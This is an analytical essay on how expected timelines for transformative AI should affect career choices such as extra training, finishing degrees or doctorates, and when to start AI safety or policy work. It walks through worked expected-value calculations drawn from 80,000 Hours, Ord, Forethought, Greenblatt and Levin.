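In its article on why AGI could arrive soon, 80,000 Hours suggests that spending a year to become 30% more productive or influential is probably worthwhile. If R years of useful work remain, someone who starts work at once produces R years of output, while someone who trains for the first year produces 1.3 × (R − 1). Training therefore produces more output if R is more than 1.3 / 0.3, or about 4.3 years.

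80,000 Hours bases the rule on a period of 4 to 15 years in which people could have an unusually large impact. If the period lasts four years, the rule narrowly fails, because a year of training leaves three years at the higher rate, which are worth 3.9 ordinary years. If it lasts 15 years, the remaining 14 are worth 18.2 ordinary years, or 21% more than without training. Someone who thinks every length between 4 and 15 years is equally likely would gain about 16% on average by training, and would lose very little if the period lasted only four years.

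The rule also works well when the arrival date is uncertain. If the chance of arrival is the same every year and the career is long, a 30% gain is worth a year of training unless that chance is above about 23%. A 23% annual chance puts the median arrival only about two years and eight months away. Someone who thinks AI will probably arrive within two years should therefore decline the training, but most of the forecasters who expect an early date give a range wide enough to justify it.

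It is harder to know whether a course will produce a 30% gain. 80,000 Hours means a gain relative to what the person would otherwise have done, and people also improve at work. If a year in a junior policy job would make a graduate 10% more productive, a year of study has to make her 43% more productive than she is today for a 30% gain. That gain is easier to reach for someone whose job teaches them nothing.

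If the training lasts longer, the gain also has to recur each year. Five years that each added 30% would make a person 3.7 times as productive, enough to justify the training even if the annual chance of arrival is 20%. But the first year of learning to program usually adds far more than the fifth, so someone who can leave after any year should judge each further year by what it adds. If the annual chance is 10%, a further year has to raise productivity by about 11% to be worthwhile. Some qualifications can't be judged year by year, because employers may value four years of a five-year course hardly more than none.

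### A book that takes five years

Ord's example of a book is different because much of the value comes at the end. In his essay for Forethought, he allows five years for it, which includes winning a contract, waiting for the publisher and then waiting at least another year for the book to have much effect. With a one-in-five chance that AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its value.

A project with that discount has to be 1.25 times as good as something that takes effect immediately. But the author's alternative to the book would probably take time too. She might publish articles throughout the five years, and AI could arrive before she had finished them. If the annual chance of AI arriving is constant, work spread evenly over the five years keeps about 90% of its value, so the book has to be only about 12% better than the articles.

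However, a good book can keep influencing readers for years. If a book published in year five has its effect spread evenly over the following ten years, and the annual chance of transformative AI arriving stays the same, it keeps about 65% of its value. Ord's figure of 80% is right for a book meant to influence one decision soon after publication, but a little too high for one that he hopes people will still be reading a decade later.

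He has faced this choice himself. When he began *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, he wasn't sure he should write it because he thought AGI might be too close. He had time to finish it, and he now meets people who say it led them to work on these risks. After it came out, he thought for a while that it was too late to write another, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. One success doesn't show that the odds were good, but authors often accept larger risks of failure than one in five for other reasons.

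### A first-year student's calculation

One first-year university student compared two plans. The first was to study machine learning full time and try to contribute to AI safety as soon as possible. The second was to stay at university, build foundations and perhaps help attract others to the field.

The student thought that short and medium timelines were about equally likely. Starting immediately would produce 5 units of impact if timelines were short and 2 if they were medium. Staying at university would produce nothing if timelines were short and 50 if they were medium. The expected values are:

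- Starting now: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5
- Staying: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25

On these numbers, staying is about seven times as good as starting immediately. Starting immediately would be the better choice only if the student were more than about 91% confident in short timelines.

The student admits that the numbers are made up, and the 50 does nearly all the work. If staying is worth X when timelines are medium, the break-even confidence is:

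p = (X − 2) / (X + 3)

The break-even probability of early arrival is 78% when X is 20, 62% when X is 10, and exactly 50% when X is 7. So at even odds, the student should stay as long as staying is worth more than 7, a much weaker requirement than 50. But someone who is 80% confident in short timelines needs staying to be worth more than 22.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd guesses that someone with ten years in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a fresh graduate. That gain comes from ten years of work, so it doesn't support a payoff as large as 50 here. The student is choosing between finishing a degree and starting work earlier, and either way would have years to gain experience if timelines were medium. Staying could be worth 25 times as much only if someone who started early learned almost nothing along the way.

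The 2 is also odd, because it means that starting now achieves less when there is more time to work. The student's reason is that someone who hurries would use up their savings without acquiring deep foundations. This could happen to a student who leaves with no job or mentor, but it is less likely for one who leaves to join a good research team.

Suppose starting now is worth 35 when timelines are medium, so finishing the degree makes the student about 1.4 times as effective. At even odds, staying is still better, by 25 to 20. But the break-even confidence in short timelines falls to 75%, so a student who is 80% confident in them should leave. With the original numbers, the same student should stay, by 10 to 4.4.

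### How often the slow option stays best

In the Forethought essay, Ord imagines people who, leaving aside the arrival of AI, have found that their best option would take 5 to 10 years to produce benefits. He guesses that it would still be their best option about half the time after they took AI into account. He reasons that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, so it can lose a lot of value and still come first.

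On Ord's own forecast, the loss is fairly small. An option that takes five years to produce results keeps 80% of its value, and one that takes ten keeps at least half. The slow option therefore has to start out between 1.25 and 2 times as good to stay ahead of one that takes effect immediately. If the best options were usually several times better than the alternatives, far more than half of them would still be best despite the loss. Ord's lower guess makes sense because he also thinks direct work on AI safety and governance is more valuable now, while few people do it. If that doubled the value of the quick option, the slow one would have to start out between 2.5 and 4 times as good.

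Ord has seen some slow projects achieve a great deal. In 2009 he and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord estimates that together the members have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. He also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show that a slow project can be worth far more than several times the alternative, but they don't show how often, because they leave out slow projects that failed, such as organisations that closed after three years.

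The guess would be wrong for someone who expects AI much sooner than Ord does. At an annual chance of 20%, an option that takes five years to produce results has to be 2.7 times as good as an immediate one, and an option that takes ten years has to be 7.4 times as good. The guess would also be wrong for people whose options are close in value. If a graduate thinks a doctorate would be 20% more useful than a research job she has already been offered, even Ord's discount would outweigh the doctorate's advantage.

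Ord's guess could also fail because of overconfidence. People who compare several uncertain options tend to pick one they have overrated, and it is harder to estimate what a new organisation will achieve in ten years than what a job will achieve next year. If someone believes the organisation would be three times as good as the job, and the true figure is 1.5, they may choose the organisation when they should take the job. The guess also covers only people whose best option was already slow, so it gives no reason to turn down a good job available now and look for something slower.

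## Whether work done early counts for more

For people who want to reduce the risks from AI, a year of work in 2027 may count for much more or much less than a year in 2035. A safety researcher might be one of a thousand people on the problem in 2027 and one of ten thousand in 2035, but by then she might also be far better at her job. So to plan her career, she needs to know how much difference her work would make at each date, as well as when transformative AI is likely to arrive.

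She then has to multiply leverage by probability. Suppose she thinks AI is twice as likely to arrive in the 2030s as before 2030, but that she could do three times as much good if it came before 2030. The early scenario then deserves more of her attention, by three to two, even though she thinks it is less likely. If she could do only 1.5 times as much good in the early scenario, the later scenario would deserve more.

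### Reasons to give early arrival more weight

If AI arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on its dangers. Suppose the field stays at 1,000 people, roughly the size of AI safety in 2025. One extra person-year of work adds one part in 2,000 to the field's total over two years, but only one part in 10,000 over ten. If the field instead grows by 25% a year, it does about 33,000 person-years of work in ten years, and the extra year is about 15 times as large a share of the two-year total as of the ten-year total.

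A larger share doesn't always mean a larger effect. A reader of a 2014 essay by Ord pointed out that someone who solves the easy problems early leaves only harder ones for other people. Somebody else would probably have solved the easy problems anyway, unless AI came before they had the chance. So neglectedness doesn't make work done in 2027 more valuable unless AI arrives soon afterwards, say in 2029.

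People also know more about what an early arrival would look like. Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks most people in the field should focus on early scenarios, points out that we probably know which countries and companies would build the AI, which techniques they would use and which politicians would be in charge. Someone preparing for 2040 has to guess all of these. In his 2014 essay, Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, because it could easily address the wrong risk or duplicate what others would do with better tools. He relied on a survey whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, then 26 years away. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, about 12 years away, so the discount should be much smaller.

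Early scenarios may be more dangerous, too. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI arrives before 2030, with a 30% risk of catastrophe if it does and a 5% risk if it comes later. The early scenario then contributes 7.5 percentage points of risk and the later one 3.75, so two-thirds of the risk comes from the early scenario even though it is less likely. For someone who puts the risks at 90% and 60%, only a third of the risk comes from the early scenario, which may also be so dangerous that one more researcher would make little difference. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests that a person this pessimistic might do better to focus on late arrival, because humanity has a reasonable chance there and extra effort could tip the balance.

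Delaney also argues that it is easier to switch from short-term plans to long-term ones than the other way round. A researcher who prepares for AI to arrive in 2028 can start a doctorate in 2029 if it hasn't, but a student who prepares for 2040 can't get back the years spent on a doctorate if AI arrives halfway through it. Greenblatt likewise expects work on early scenarios to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, and work on late scenarios to be less useful if AI comes early.

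But someone who waits until 2029 to found a research field loses three years of its growth, and by then a mortgage or fatigue may keep them from switching. Planning for an early arrival can also do harm if AI comes late. For example, AI companies can use the belief that powerful AI is imminent to justify racing to build it first.

### Reasons to give late arrival more weight

Many people who work on AI safety are still in their twenties or early thirties, and their influence is growing quickly. They will have more influence if transformative AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives sooner, so Todd weighs a person's growing ability against any fall in leverage.

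Some work also has to happen in sequence. Governments can't ratify a treaty on AI until negotiators have agreed on what it should restrict, and the negotiators can't agree on that until somebody has worked out what inspectors could check. Hiring ten times as many negotiators would not make this ten times as fast. Ord gave this as a reason to start some research early, but he was less certain of it than of anything else in his essay, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

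Work that is useful only if AI comes late may therefore still have to begin now. *You should delay engineering heavy research*, an essay about which safety research can wait until AI can help with it, includes policy discussions and new research agendas among the things worth starting early, because ideas take time to spread. The essay adds the condition that the work must be able to change what other researchers do before AI becomes much more capable. A well-known professor can probably meet that condition more easily than a first-year student.

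The field's growth is a reason to invest in it as well as a reason to hurry. Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement in its early days could well produce a hundred hours of work later. That return takes years, and it stops once the most interested people have joined. According to a footnote in *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of a research note by Forethought, the number of effective altruists grew by 10–20% a year from 2015 to 2020, by Todd's estimate, and the money they had committed rose from $10 billion in 2015 to $46 billion in 2021. But $16.5 billion of that came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. The footnote puts growth without FTX at 24% a year, though over six years it works out closer to 20%. At 10–25% a year, resources would grow between twofold and sixfold from 2027 to 2035, barring another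 collapse like FTX's.

The politics of AI safety may improve with time. Someone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to calls for AI safety rules has a reason to prepare for the next one, which takes office in January 2029. But the next administration might be no more willing to listen, and people who work on AI safety could lose influence over the leading AI projects. Many of them now work at or with the leading AI companies. They would probably find it harder to influence a government project, and harder still if the leading project were in China.

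These arguments apply more to some people than to others. Delaney thinks staff at the leading AI companies and people in key government roles should focus more on very early scenarios, and high-school students more on later ones, even if they all agree about when transformative AI will arrive.

### Forethought's three dates

In January 2026, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill questioned whether early scenarios really offer more leverage. They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they describe as a rough research note:

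- **By the end of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI, in a world much like the present one. Governments have made little use of AI, no binding international agreements exist, and people who want to make AI safer have more money than they can spend well.
- **By the end of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, but China may have overtaken it. Governments and businesses have had about a decade to get used to AI at today's level or better.
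- **By the end of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. AI has been part of ordinary life for years, and progress after the automation of research is slower than in the other two scenarios.

Taylor and MacAskill then separate two ways of doing good. One is to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. The other is to make the future better if there is no takeover, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to stage a coup. In simplified form:

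Value of preventing takeover = cut in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover

Value of improving the future = improvement in that future × chance of avoiding takeover

Someone who works on takeover therefore has to care about problems that other people are trying to solve. Suppose a researcher could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in either of two scenarios. If avoiding takeover would lead to a dictatorship in the first and a free society in the second, she does far more good in the second. People who argue for focusing on early arrival usually count only the cut in risk.

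It isn't clear which arrival date would lead to the best future. Taylor and MacAskill expect AI to improve more slowly after a late arrival, partly because better software can speed up AI research faster than new chip factories can, and companies will probably automate the software work first. Slower progress would give institutions more warning and more time to use AI to solve the problems it creates. People would also have had eight or 18 more years to study those problems than if AI arrived in 2027. But China would probably have more influence, which Taylor and MacAskill think would increase the risk that a few people take control. The world would also spend longer in a period when AI could help people make biological weapons but couldn't yet provide a defence against them.

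### How they got 30–50%

In an appendix, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how good the future would be at each date, assuming no AI takeover. On their scale, a takeover counts as 0 and the best achievable future as 1. They each multiplied four probabilities, with each one conditional on the outcomes in the rows above it going well.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
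|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people not gaining control of nearly all resources | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values holding power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Those people not settling on bad values or failing to strike deals with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
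| All four | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

On Taylor's figures, the future is worth 29% more if AI research is automated by 2035 than if it is automated by 2027, and on MacAskill's, 54% more. They report this as 30–50%. For 2045, the appendix lists 0.14 for Taylor, but her four figures multiply to 0.16. With that correction, the future is worth roughly 60–75% more if automation comes by 2035 than if it comes by 2045, rather than the 55–90% Taylor and MacAskill give.

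Taylor's reasoning about power is the easiest to follow. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of such an advantage, with a 50% risk that a few people then take control. The overall risk is therefore about 19% from the United States and 5% from China, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding both outcomes. For 2035, the risk from the United States falls to 5.5%, but the risk from China rises to 15%. The total changes little because China's larger role cancels most of the benefit of a better-prepared United States.

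Most of the 30–50% comes from the last two probabilities, those for values and bargaining. If the dates differed only in the first two, the future would be worth 4–6% more in 2035 than in 2027. But the figures for values and bargaining have the least evidence behind them. Taylor calls her figures for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unconfident about the bargaining one. Part of the difference in values reflects power, since a world run by 100 people would pass the test in the first row but could still have very few good people in charge.

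The calculation also assumes that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible, so a peaceful and prosperous world with somewhat mistaken values would be worth almost nothing. Someone who thinks such a world would be nearly as good as the best one should give little weight to the last two probabilities, and would then see almost no difference between 2027 and 2035.

Taylor and MacAskill don't put much trust in their own numbers. They first expected later dates to look better, because early arrival seemed so chaotic, but changed their minds largely because of China. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 look best. They consider the general method more important than the figures, and it seems sounder. Anyone working to prevent AI takeover has to consider how good the future would be if they succeeded.

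### Different advice for workers and funders

If the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, a person has more leverage in 2027 only if they could cut takeover risk by at least that much more there. A researcher who could cut it twice as much in the 2027 scenario should focus on that scenario by either author's estimate. One who could cut it 1.4 times as much should focus on 2027 by Taylor's estimate and on 2035 by MacAskill's. These comparisons leave out how likely each scenario is. Someone who thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely would need to cut the risk by about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in the 2027 one to justify focusing on it.

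Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers meet the test if they can start immediately. If AI arrives soon, there will be little time to train anyone new, so people who are already useful will be scarce. This doesn't apply to a graduate who would need two years to become useful, since she might have no effect on an AI that arrived in 2027.

Taylor and MacAskill advise funders who want to prevent takeover to focus on dates closer to 2035, because of the same shortage of people. A foundation can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, since new organisations take time to hire and train staff. By 2035 it could have built them up gradually. It might also be able to pay for AI workers to do safety research, as many as it could afford, without having to recruit each one.

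Other models of how quickly funders should spend give widely different answers. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%, when the actual rate was at most 3%. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes an older model in which the best rate is at most 5% even if AGI arrives early. Workers can't apply either answer directly, because they can't save working hours from 2027 to use in 2035. The closest equivalent is to use those hours for training.

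For people who want to improve the future in other ways, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend focusing on scenarios where transformative AI arrives late, such as in 2045. They think humanity is more likely to avoid an AI takeover in those scenarios, so improvements are less likely to go to waste. More people will have worked on AI safety, and slower progress will make it easier to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. But today's AI may be unusually safe because it learns about human values from human writing, and a later kind of AI might not. Taylor and MacAskill are also unsure whether people could improve the future more if AI arrived in 2045 than in 2027, because people would know more but probably have less influence over its developers.

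If a large share of the work should go into improving the future, and that work has more leverage when AI comes late, then many people should plan for a late arrival. Greenblatt considers this the best argument against his own focus on early scenarios. He doesn't currently accept either premise, but says he is very uncertain about both.

### A master's degree in public policy

Trevor Levin, who posts as tlevin, applied these ideas to a student's choice between taking a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 and starting an entry-level policy job immediately. He assumed that the degree would make her 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that, and that her effectiveness would otherwise stay the same.

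If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, she could work for seven years without the degree or five years with it. Five years at 1.4 times the impact would achieve as much as seven years without the degree, so the two options would have equal impact.

The degree comes out slightly ahead when Levin spreads the arrival date over several four-year periods, but that lead depends on the distribution he uses. With a constant annual chance of arrival and the same median, the options are still almost equal, because the chance that AI arrives before she graduates offsets the chance that she gets to use the degree after 2033. Uncertainty about the date usually favours training more than this, but here the degree stops helping in 2036. If it helped for as long as she worked, she would achieve about 15% more by taking it.

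Levin then considers when the decisions that will shape AI's effects are made, instead of when AI arrives. Companies and governments have probably made some of these decisions already. They will make others shortly before or after AI becomes dangerous, and others much later, when people decide what to do with it. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that AI research is fully automated by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031, but he assigns only 15% of the decisions' total importance to those made before 2029. He assigns 25% to 2029–32, 20% to 2033–36 and 40% to later years.

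If the student's work affects decisions in proportion to their importance, starting now is worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 units up to the end of 2036. With the degree, she misses the first 15 but gets 1.4 × 45 = 63 units from the rest. Her work after 2036 is worth the same either way, so the degree is better by a slightly larger margin than before.

But this accounts only for how important the decisions are, not how much one person can affect them. Levin uses Greenblatt's arguments about neglectedness and predictability to weight decisions before 2029 three times as heavily as those in 2029–36, and decisions after 2036 a third as heavily.

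| Period | Share of decision importance | Multiplier | Importance × multiplier | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–32 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–36 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

Up to the end of 2036, starting now is worth 44 + 24 + 19 = 87 on the adjusted shares, and the degree is worth 1.4 × (24 + 19), or about 60. The degree now falls well short because the student would spend the two years that count most in a classroom. Levin compares her to someone going to a fire, who does better to go immediately with a weaker hose than later with a stronger one.

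He will probably not go back to his own master's degree after four years' leave, but he doesn't conclude that nobody should take one. He notes that the degree would still be quite useful if AI didn't arrive before 2029. Research aimed specifically at a late arrival is riskier, because researchers have to guess what AI and the world will look like by then.

### How little it takes to change the answer

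The student doesn't need to believe in a threefold multiplier to turn the degree down. If she contributes nothing in 2027–28, and work in those years counts k times as much as work in 2029–36, starting now is worth 15k + 45 and the degree is worth 63. The two are equal when:

k = 0.4 × 45 / 15 = 1.2

She should start now if early work counts for more than about 1.2 times as much as later work, and otherwise take the degree. The table shows how changing each assumption on its own moves this threshold.

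| Assumption | Early multiplier at which the options tie |
|---|---|
| Levin's example | 1.2 |
| The degree makes her 20% more effective | 0.6 |
| The degree makes her twice as effective | 3.0 |
| She does half her normal amount of useful work while studying | 2.4 |
| The 40% gain continues after 2036, when work counts a third as much | 1.6 |
| Only 12% of decision importance falls in 2027–28 | 1.5 |

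The 12% takes into account decisions that companies and governments made in 2026. Greenblatt's 15% covers everything before 2029, including what has already happened, which she can no longer affect.

A small error in Greenblatt's shares would also change the answer. If 18% of decision importance fell in 2027–28, and the share for 2029–36 stayed at 45%, the options would tie without any multiplier. Such an error would not be surprising. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. He also called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning they change as he thinks about them.

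Levin's example also assumes that work done in 2027–28 affects only the decisions of those two years. A report she wrote in 2027 might still influence a law in 2031, which is a reason to start now. But someone in her first policy job may spend much of it taking minutes and checking footnotes. If she had almost no influence over decisions before 2029, she would lose little by missing those decisions, however important they were.

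The evidence for the multiplier is very weak. Levin took his figures from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey inside Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that funds AI safety work. He admits that the figures could be completely wrong, and defends them by saying that the arguments for higher ratios seem about as good as the arguments for lower ones. The grantmaker's staff may also be more inclined than most people to think that current work on AI safety is especially valuable.

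Much better evidence would be hard to get. Researchers can count how many people work on AI safety in a given year, but they can't rerun history without one of them to see what changes. Even after AI arrives, nobody will know how much a policy graduate would have achieved if AI had come eight years later. A reasonable multiplier could be far from 1.2 in either direction. The neglectedness argument could justify one well above three if the field keeps growing fast, while a young person whose abilities are improving quickly could reasonably use a figure below one for her own work.

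So the student would probably learn more by investigating her own options than by refining the multiplier. She can ask people with the degree whether it made them close to 40% more effective, and ask employers what she would do in her first two years. If she can keep doing useful policy work for about 60% of her normal hours while she studies, the degree is as good as starting now, even with Levin's multiplier of three.

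## Leaving college, doctorates and long professional training

Levin's student had to weigh two years of study against starting work, and some undergraduates have applied the same reasoning to college as a whole. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* retells a 2025 Forbes report about Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared that AGI would kill her before she could graduate. She had also hoped to meet people at MIT who wanted to make AI safe, and was apparently disappointed. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and has no plans to go back.

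Forbes also quoted Jurković, who had belonged to Harvard's AI safety club. He said that if AI is about to automate someone's career by the end of the decade, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career". At the time he thought AGI was maybe four years away and full automation of the economy maybe five or six.

Jurković expects work to run out, which is a reason to start almost any career early. But Blair left college because she thinks most of the ways AGI could arrive end in human extinction, and her choice of employer fits that reason. If she is right, a well-paid job would do her no more good than a degree, and leaving college makes sense mainly for someone who can help prevent extinction or who would rather spend the remaining years on something else.

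Landymore names no student other than Blair who left because of AGI. He says that many are leaving to join AI start-ups, but students have always left college for good jobs. Stories like Blair's show that some students do leave because of AGI, but they are almost no help in estimating how often this happens.

The closest thing to data is the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain, Jurković and colleagues, 2024), which went to all the college's undergraduates in April 2024. It received 326 responses, of which 273 passed a reading check and were kept. About 45% of those students worried that AI would harm their career plans, and the share was similar among those hoping to go into technology, politics or public health. One in five said AI had influenced their choice of courses.

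But the published results don't include how many had thought of leaving. About 40% of respondents expected AI to be more capable than humans in almost all regards within 30 years, and someone who expects that has plenty of time for a four-year degree. The survey is also more than two years old, so students may be more worried now.

A more common response is to change majors. The Los Angeles Times article *College students are in search of 'AI-proof' majors* (2026) cites a 2025 poll in which about 70% of college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. Josephine Timperman, a 20-year-old at Miami University in Ohio, switched from business analytics to marketing because AI could easily automate the coding and statistics she was learning. She kept analytics as a minor and plans to take a one-year master's in it.

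### Whether a year of college is a lost year

Jurković's subtraction is correct if a student produces nothing at college and would do fully useful work from the day she left. A student in August 2025 who had two years of her degree left and expected full automation in five and a half years would get 5.5 years of work if she left and 3.5 if she stayed. Finishing the degree would have to make her 1.57 times as productive for her to get as much done as she would by leaving.

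Now suppose she could do useful work for a quarter of her time while at college, and would need six months to find a job if she left. Leaving gives her five years of work. Staying gives her the equivalent of half a year's work during the degree and 3.5 years afterwards, so the degree has to make her only 1.29 times as productive. These two modest changes halve the improvement needed from the degree.

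The claim is too mild in one respect. The year of work she loses to college is her most experienced one, not her first, unless her courses teach her as much as a job would.

The bigger weakness is the fixed date. In February 2026, Jurković edited *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* to move his median date for AGI from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029, because his predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish. In November he returned it to the end of 2027. A student who started college in autumn 2025 would have seen his date move from the middle of her third year to just after her graduation and back again before she was halfway through her second year.

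Forbes also quoted Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who called AGI within five years extremely unlikely because problems such as hallucinations and reasoning errors remained unsolved. The mathematical results of 2026 make his point about reasoning errors look weaker. Even so, a student who thinks Marcus might be right has to consider the decades of work she might do with a degree.

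For someone concerned mainly with income, the decision to leave depends a lot on how much of the degree is left. Suppose finishing a degree raises a student's pay by 60%, an unfinished degree adds nothing, there are no fees, and full automation would end her earnings. With four years to go, leaving gives her higher expected earnings only if the annual chance of automation is above about 11%. That threshold rises to about 21% with two years to go and about 38% with one.

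Fees would lower all three figures. The 60% is an assumption, and published pay gaps between graduates and other workers are a poor guide to it, because people who finish college would often have earned more anyway. But the pattern holds for any qualification that raises pay only once completed. Automation may seem close enough to put someone off starting a degree but still be much too far off to justify quitting one in the final year.

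### What counts as a good enough alternative

One reply to the computer science student in *How do I plan my life* strongly discouraged almost anyone who wants a high-impact career from dropping out without an excellent outside option. Its writer had spent several years on a doctorate that they suspected AI would soon be able to do. They also thought a degree might become a more valuable signal as AI improves, because employers learn less from work tests when every applicant can use AI to produce a decent answer, and may fall back on credentials.

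That is plausible, though employers could also respond with supervised tests, trial periods or references. A student who leaves to do visible work with well-known colleagues would have references.

Some outside options are excellent. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, described a student with no professional experience who left for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Hoffmann saw no reason to make students continue when they can already get the job they want, Financial Express reports. An offer like that also makes it easier to save, which matters if automation comes early.

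*Arguments for and against me dropping out* describes a harder case. A computer science student in Atlanta had finished one year of college and wanted to work on AI safety full time, but had no concrete plan beyond some kind of generalist role. The student's reasons for leaving included short timelines, dull introductory courses, and distance from Berkeley and Washington, where much of the field meets. The reasons for staying included immaturity and the concern that, after only one year, the student might not yet know enough to contribute to a very hard problem. The student called their own belief in short timelines "pretty unprincipled".

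The post's most useful idea is to treat enrolment as a scale of engagement. The student's engagement had fallen from about 65% of full capacity in the first semester to 40% in the second, and the student expected it to drop to around 15% in the third. If full engagement means 40 hours a week, leaving at that point would free only six hours a week, though the student could also move elsewhere. The student would miss little learning. The main loss would be the credential, which another commenter called a pretty good insurance policy in case AI takes longer than the student expects.

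### Whether AI makes college more useful

*Advice to the New College Student in the AI Era* (Krishnamurthi, 2026) gives a reason to stay in college that has little to do with credentials. Krishnamurthi, a computer scientist at Brown University who has programmed for 40 years, wrote it after about eight months of intensive work with AI agents. He noticed that the tools liberated many people over 40, who already had a long list of things they wanted to make or find out and knew enough to tell when the results were wrong.

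He concludes that a student who wants to do cognitive work should leave college mentally "as close to middle-aged as possible". Students mature in this way by struggling with hard material, failing and working out why, which teaches them to notice nonsense, missing cases and flawed methods. Without that ability, he says, they will fail badly with AI tools and not know it. He thinks more jobs now require this ability, since a programmer with a team of agents does the work of a program manager, and a scientist whose agents run the experiments does the work of a graduate adviser.

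If he is right, a student who leaves early to use AI tools gives up some of what would have made her good at using them. But people over 40 acquired most of their judgement during two decades of work, so his observation is better evidence for the value of deep expertise than for the value of college. A first job under a demanding mentor might build that judgement as fast as college would, if employers still offer such jobs to beginners. Employment among the youngest workers in AI-exposed occupations gives some reason to doubt that they do.

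The argument also holds only if AI keeps making mistakes that people can catch. Someone who starts college in 2027 will graduate in 2031. If AI can check its own work better than she can by then, her judgement will have lost much of its market value before she earns anything from it. If progress slows, she could use that judgement for decades.

College builds depth only in students who do the work themselves. Hirabayashi and colleagues found that about a quarter of the Harvard students who used AI said it led them to go to office hours less, ask course staff for help less and do less of the required reading. Krishnamurthi thinks the real value of college comes from talking to staff and struggling alongside other students. He also sees more students taking too many courses at once, then turning to AI when they run out of time. Such a student may finish with a degree but very little judgement,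 and could well have learned more in a job.

### Doctorates when AGI may be three years away

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic scientist known for originating the diffusion models behind many image generators, has put the argument to graduate students in a talk. In *Advice for a (young) investigator*, Sohl-Dickstein (2025) said the talk grew out of a conversation with a graduate student who expected AGI in about three years. Later in the conversation, the student described a plan to finish a doctorate in a couple of years, find a postdoctoral post and then see what faculty jobs were available. Sohl-Dickstein thought the student took AGI seriously over beers but not when making life plans.

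He told the story again at a Stanford conference on physics and AI in June 2026. He said he didn't know what academic research would look like in ten or twenty years but was fairly sure it would be very different, according to the abridged transcript in Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：如果AGI三年内到来，读博士还有意义吗？* (2026).

The forecast affects the doctorate least, because the student would finish it in two years and the forecast was for three. The postdoc and the faculty job are more doubtful, but even they make sense if three years was the student's median estimate, which leaves an even chance of a longer wait. Sohl-Dickstein has identified a real inconsistency only if the student was close to certain of the forecast or had never considered what to do if it came true.

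His record on near-term progress is good. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve open mathematical problems within about six months. By June 2026 he could say that models had been solving some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős for about seven months. He admits he knows much less about universities. In the question period in 2025 he said there might still be tenured professors for centuries. If so, tenure could be very valuable after AGI to someone worried about income, but nearly useless to someone who wanted to affect how AGI turned out. Either way, a student starting a doctorate now would be lucky to get tenure within ten years.

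Sohl-Dickstein also warns against slow projects. A student might work hard for two years on something that they could have done in three days if they had waited two years to start. His slides turn this into a rule, which is that a project should take less time than the characteristic timescale of AI's exponential growth. A little algebra shows what that means. If a project takes D years with today's tools, and better AI halves the time needed every h years, someone who waits t years before starting will finish after:

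t + D × 2^(−t/h)

If a project would take time D when started now, and the time needed halves every h, waiting brings the finish forward only if D is more than about 1.44 times h. Going from two years to three days over a two-year period takes about eight halvings, or one every three months. At that pace, any project that would now take longer than about four months is worth postponing, and a two-year project finishes soonest if the student waits seven months and then works for four. If the time needed halves only once a year, the threshold rises to 17 months, and the best delay finishes a two-year project just one month earlier.

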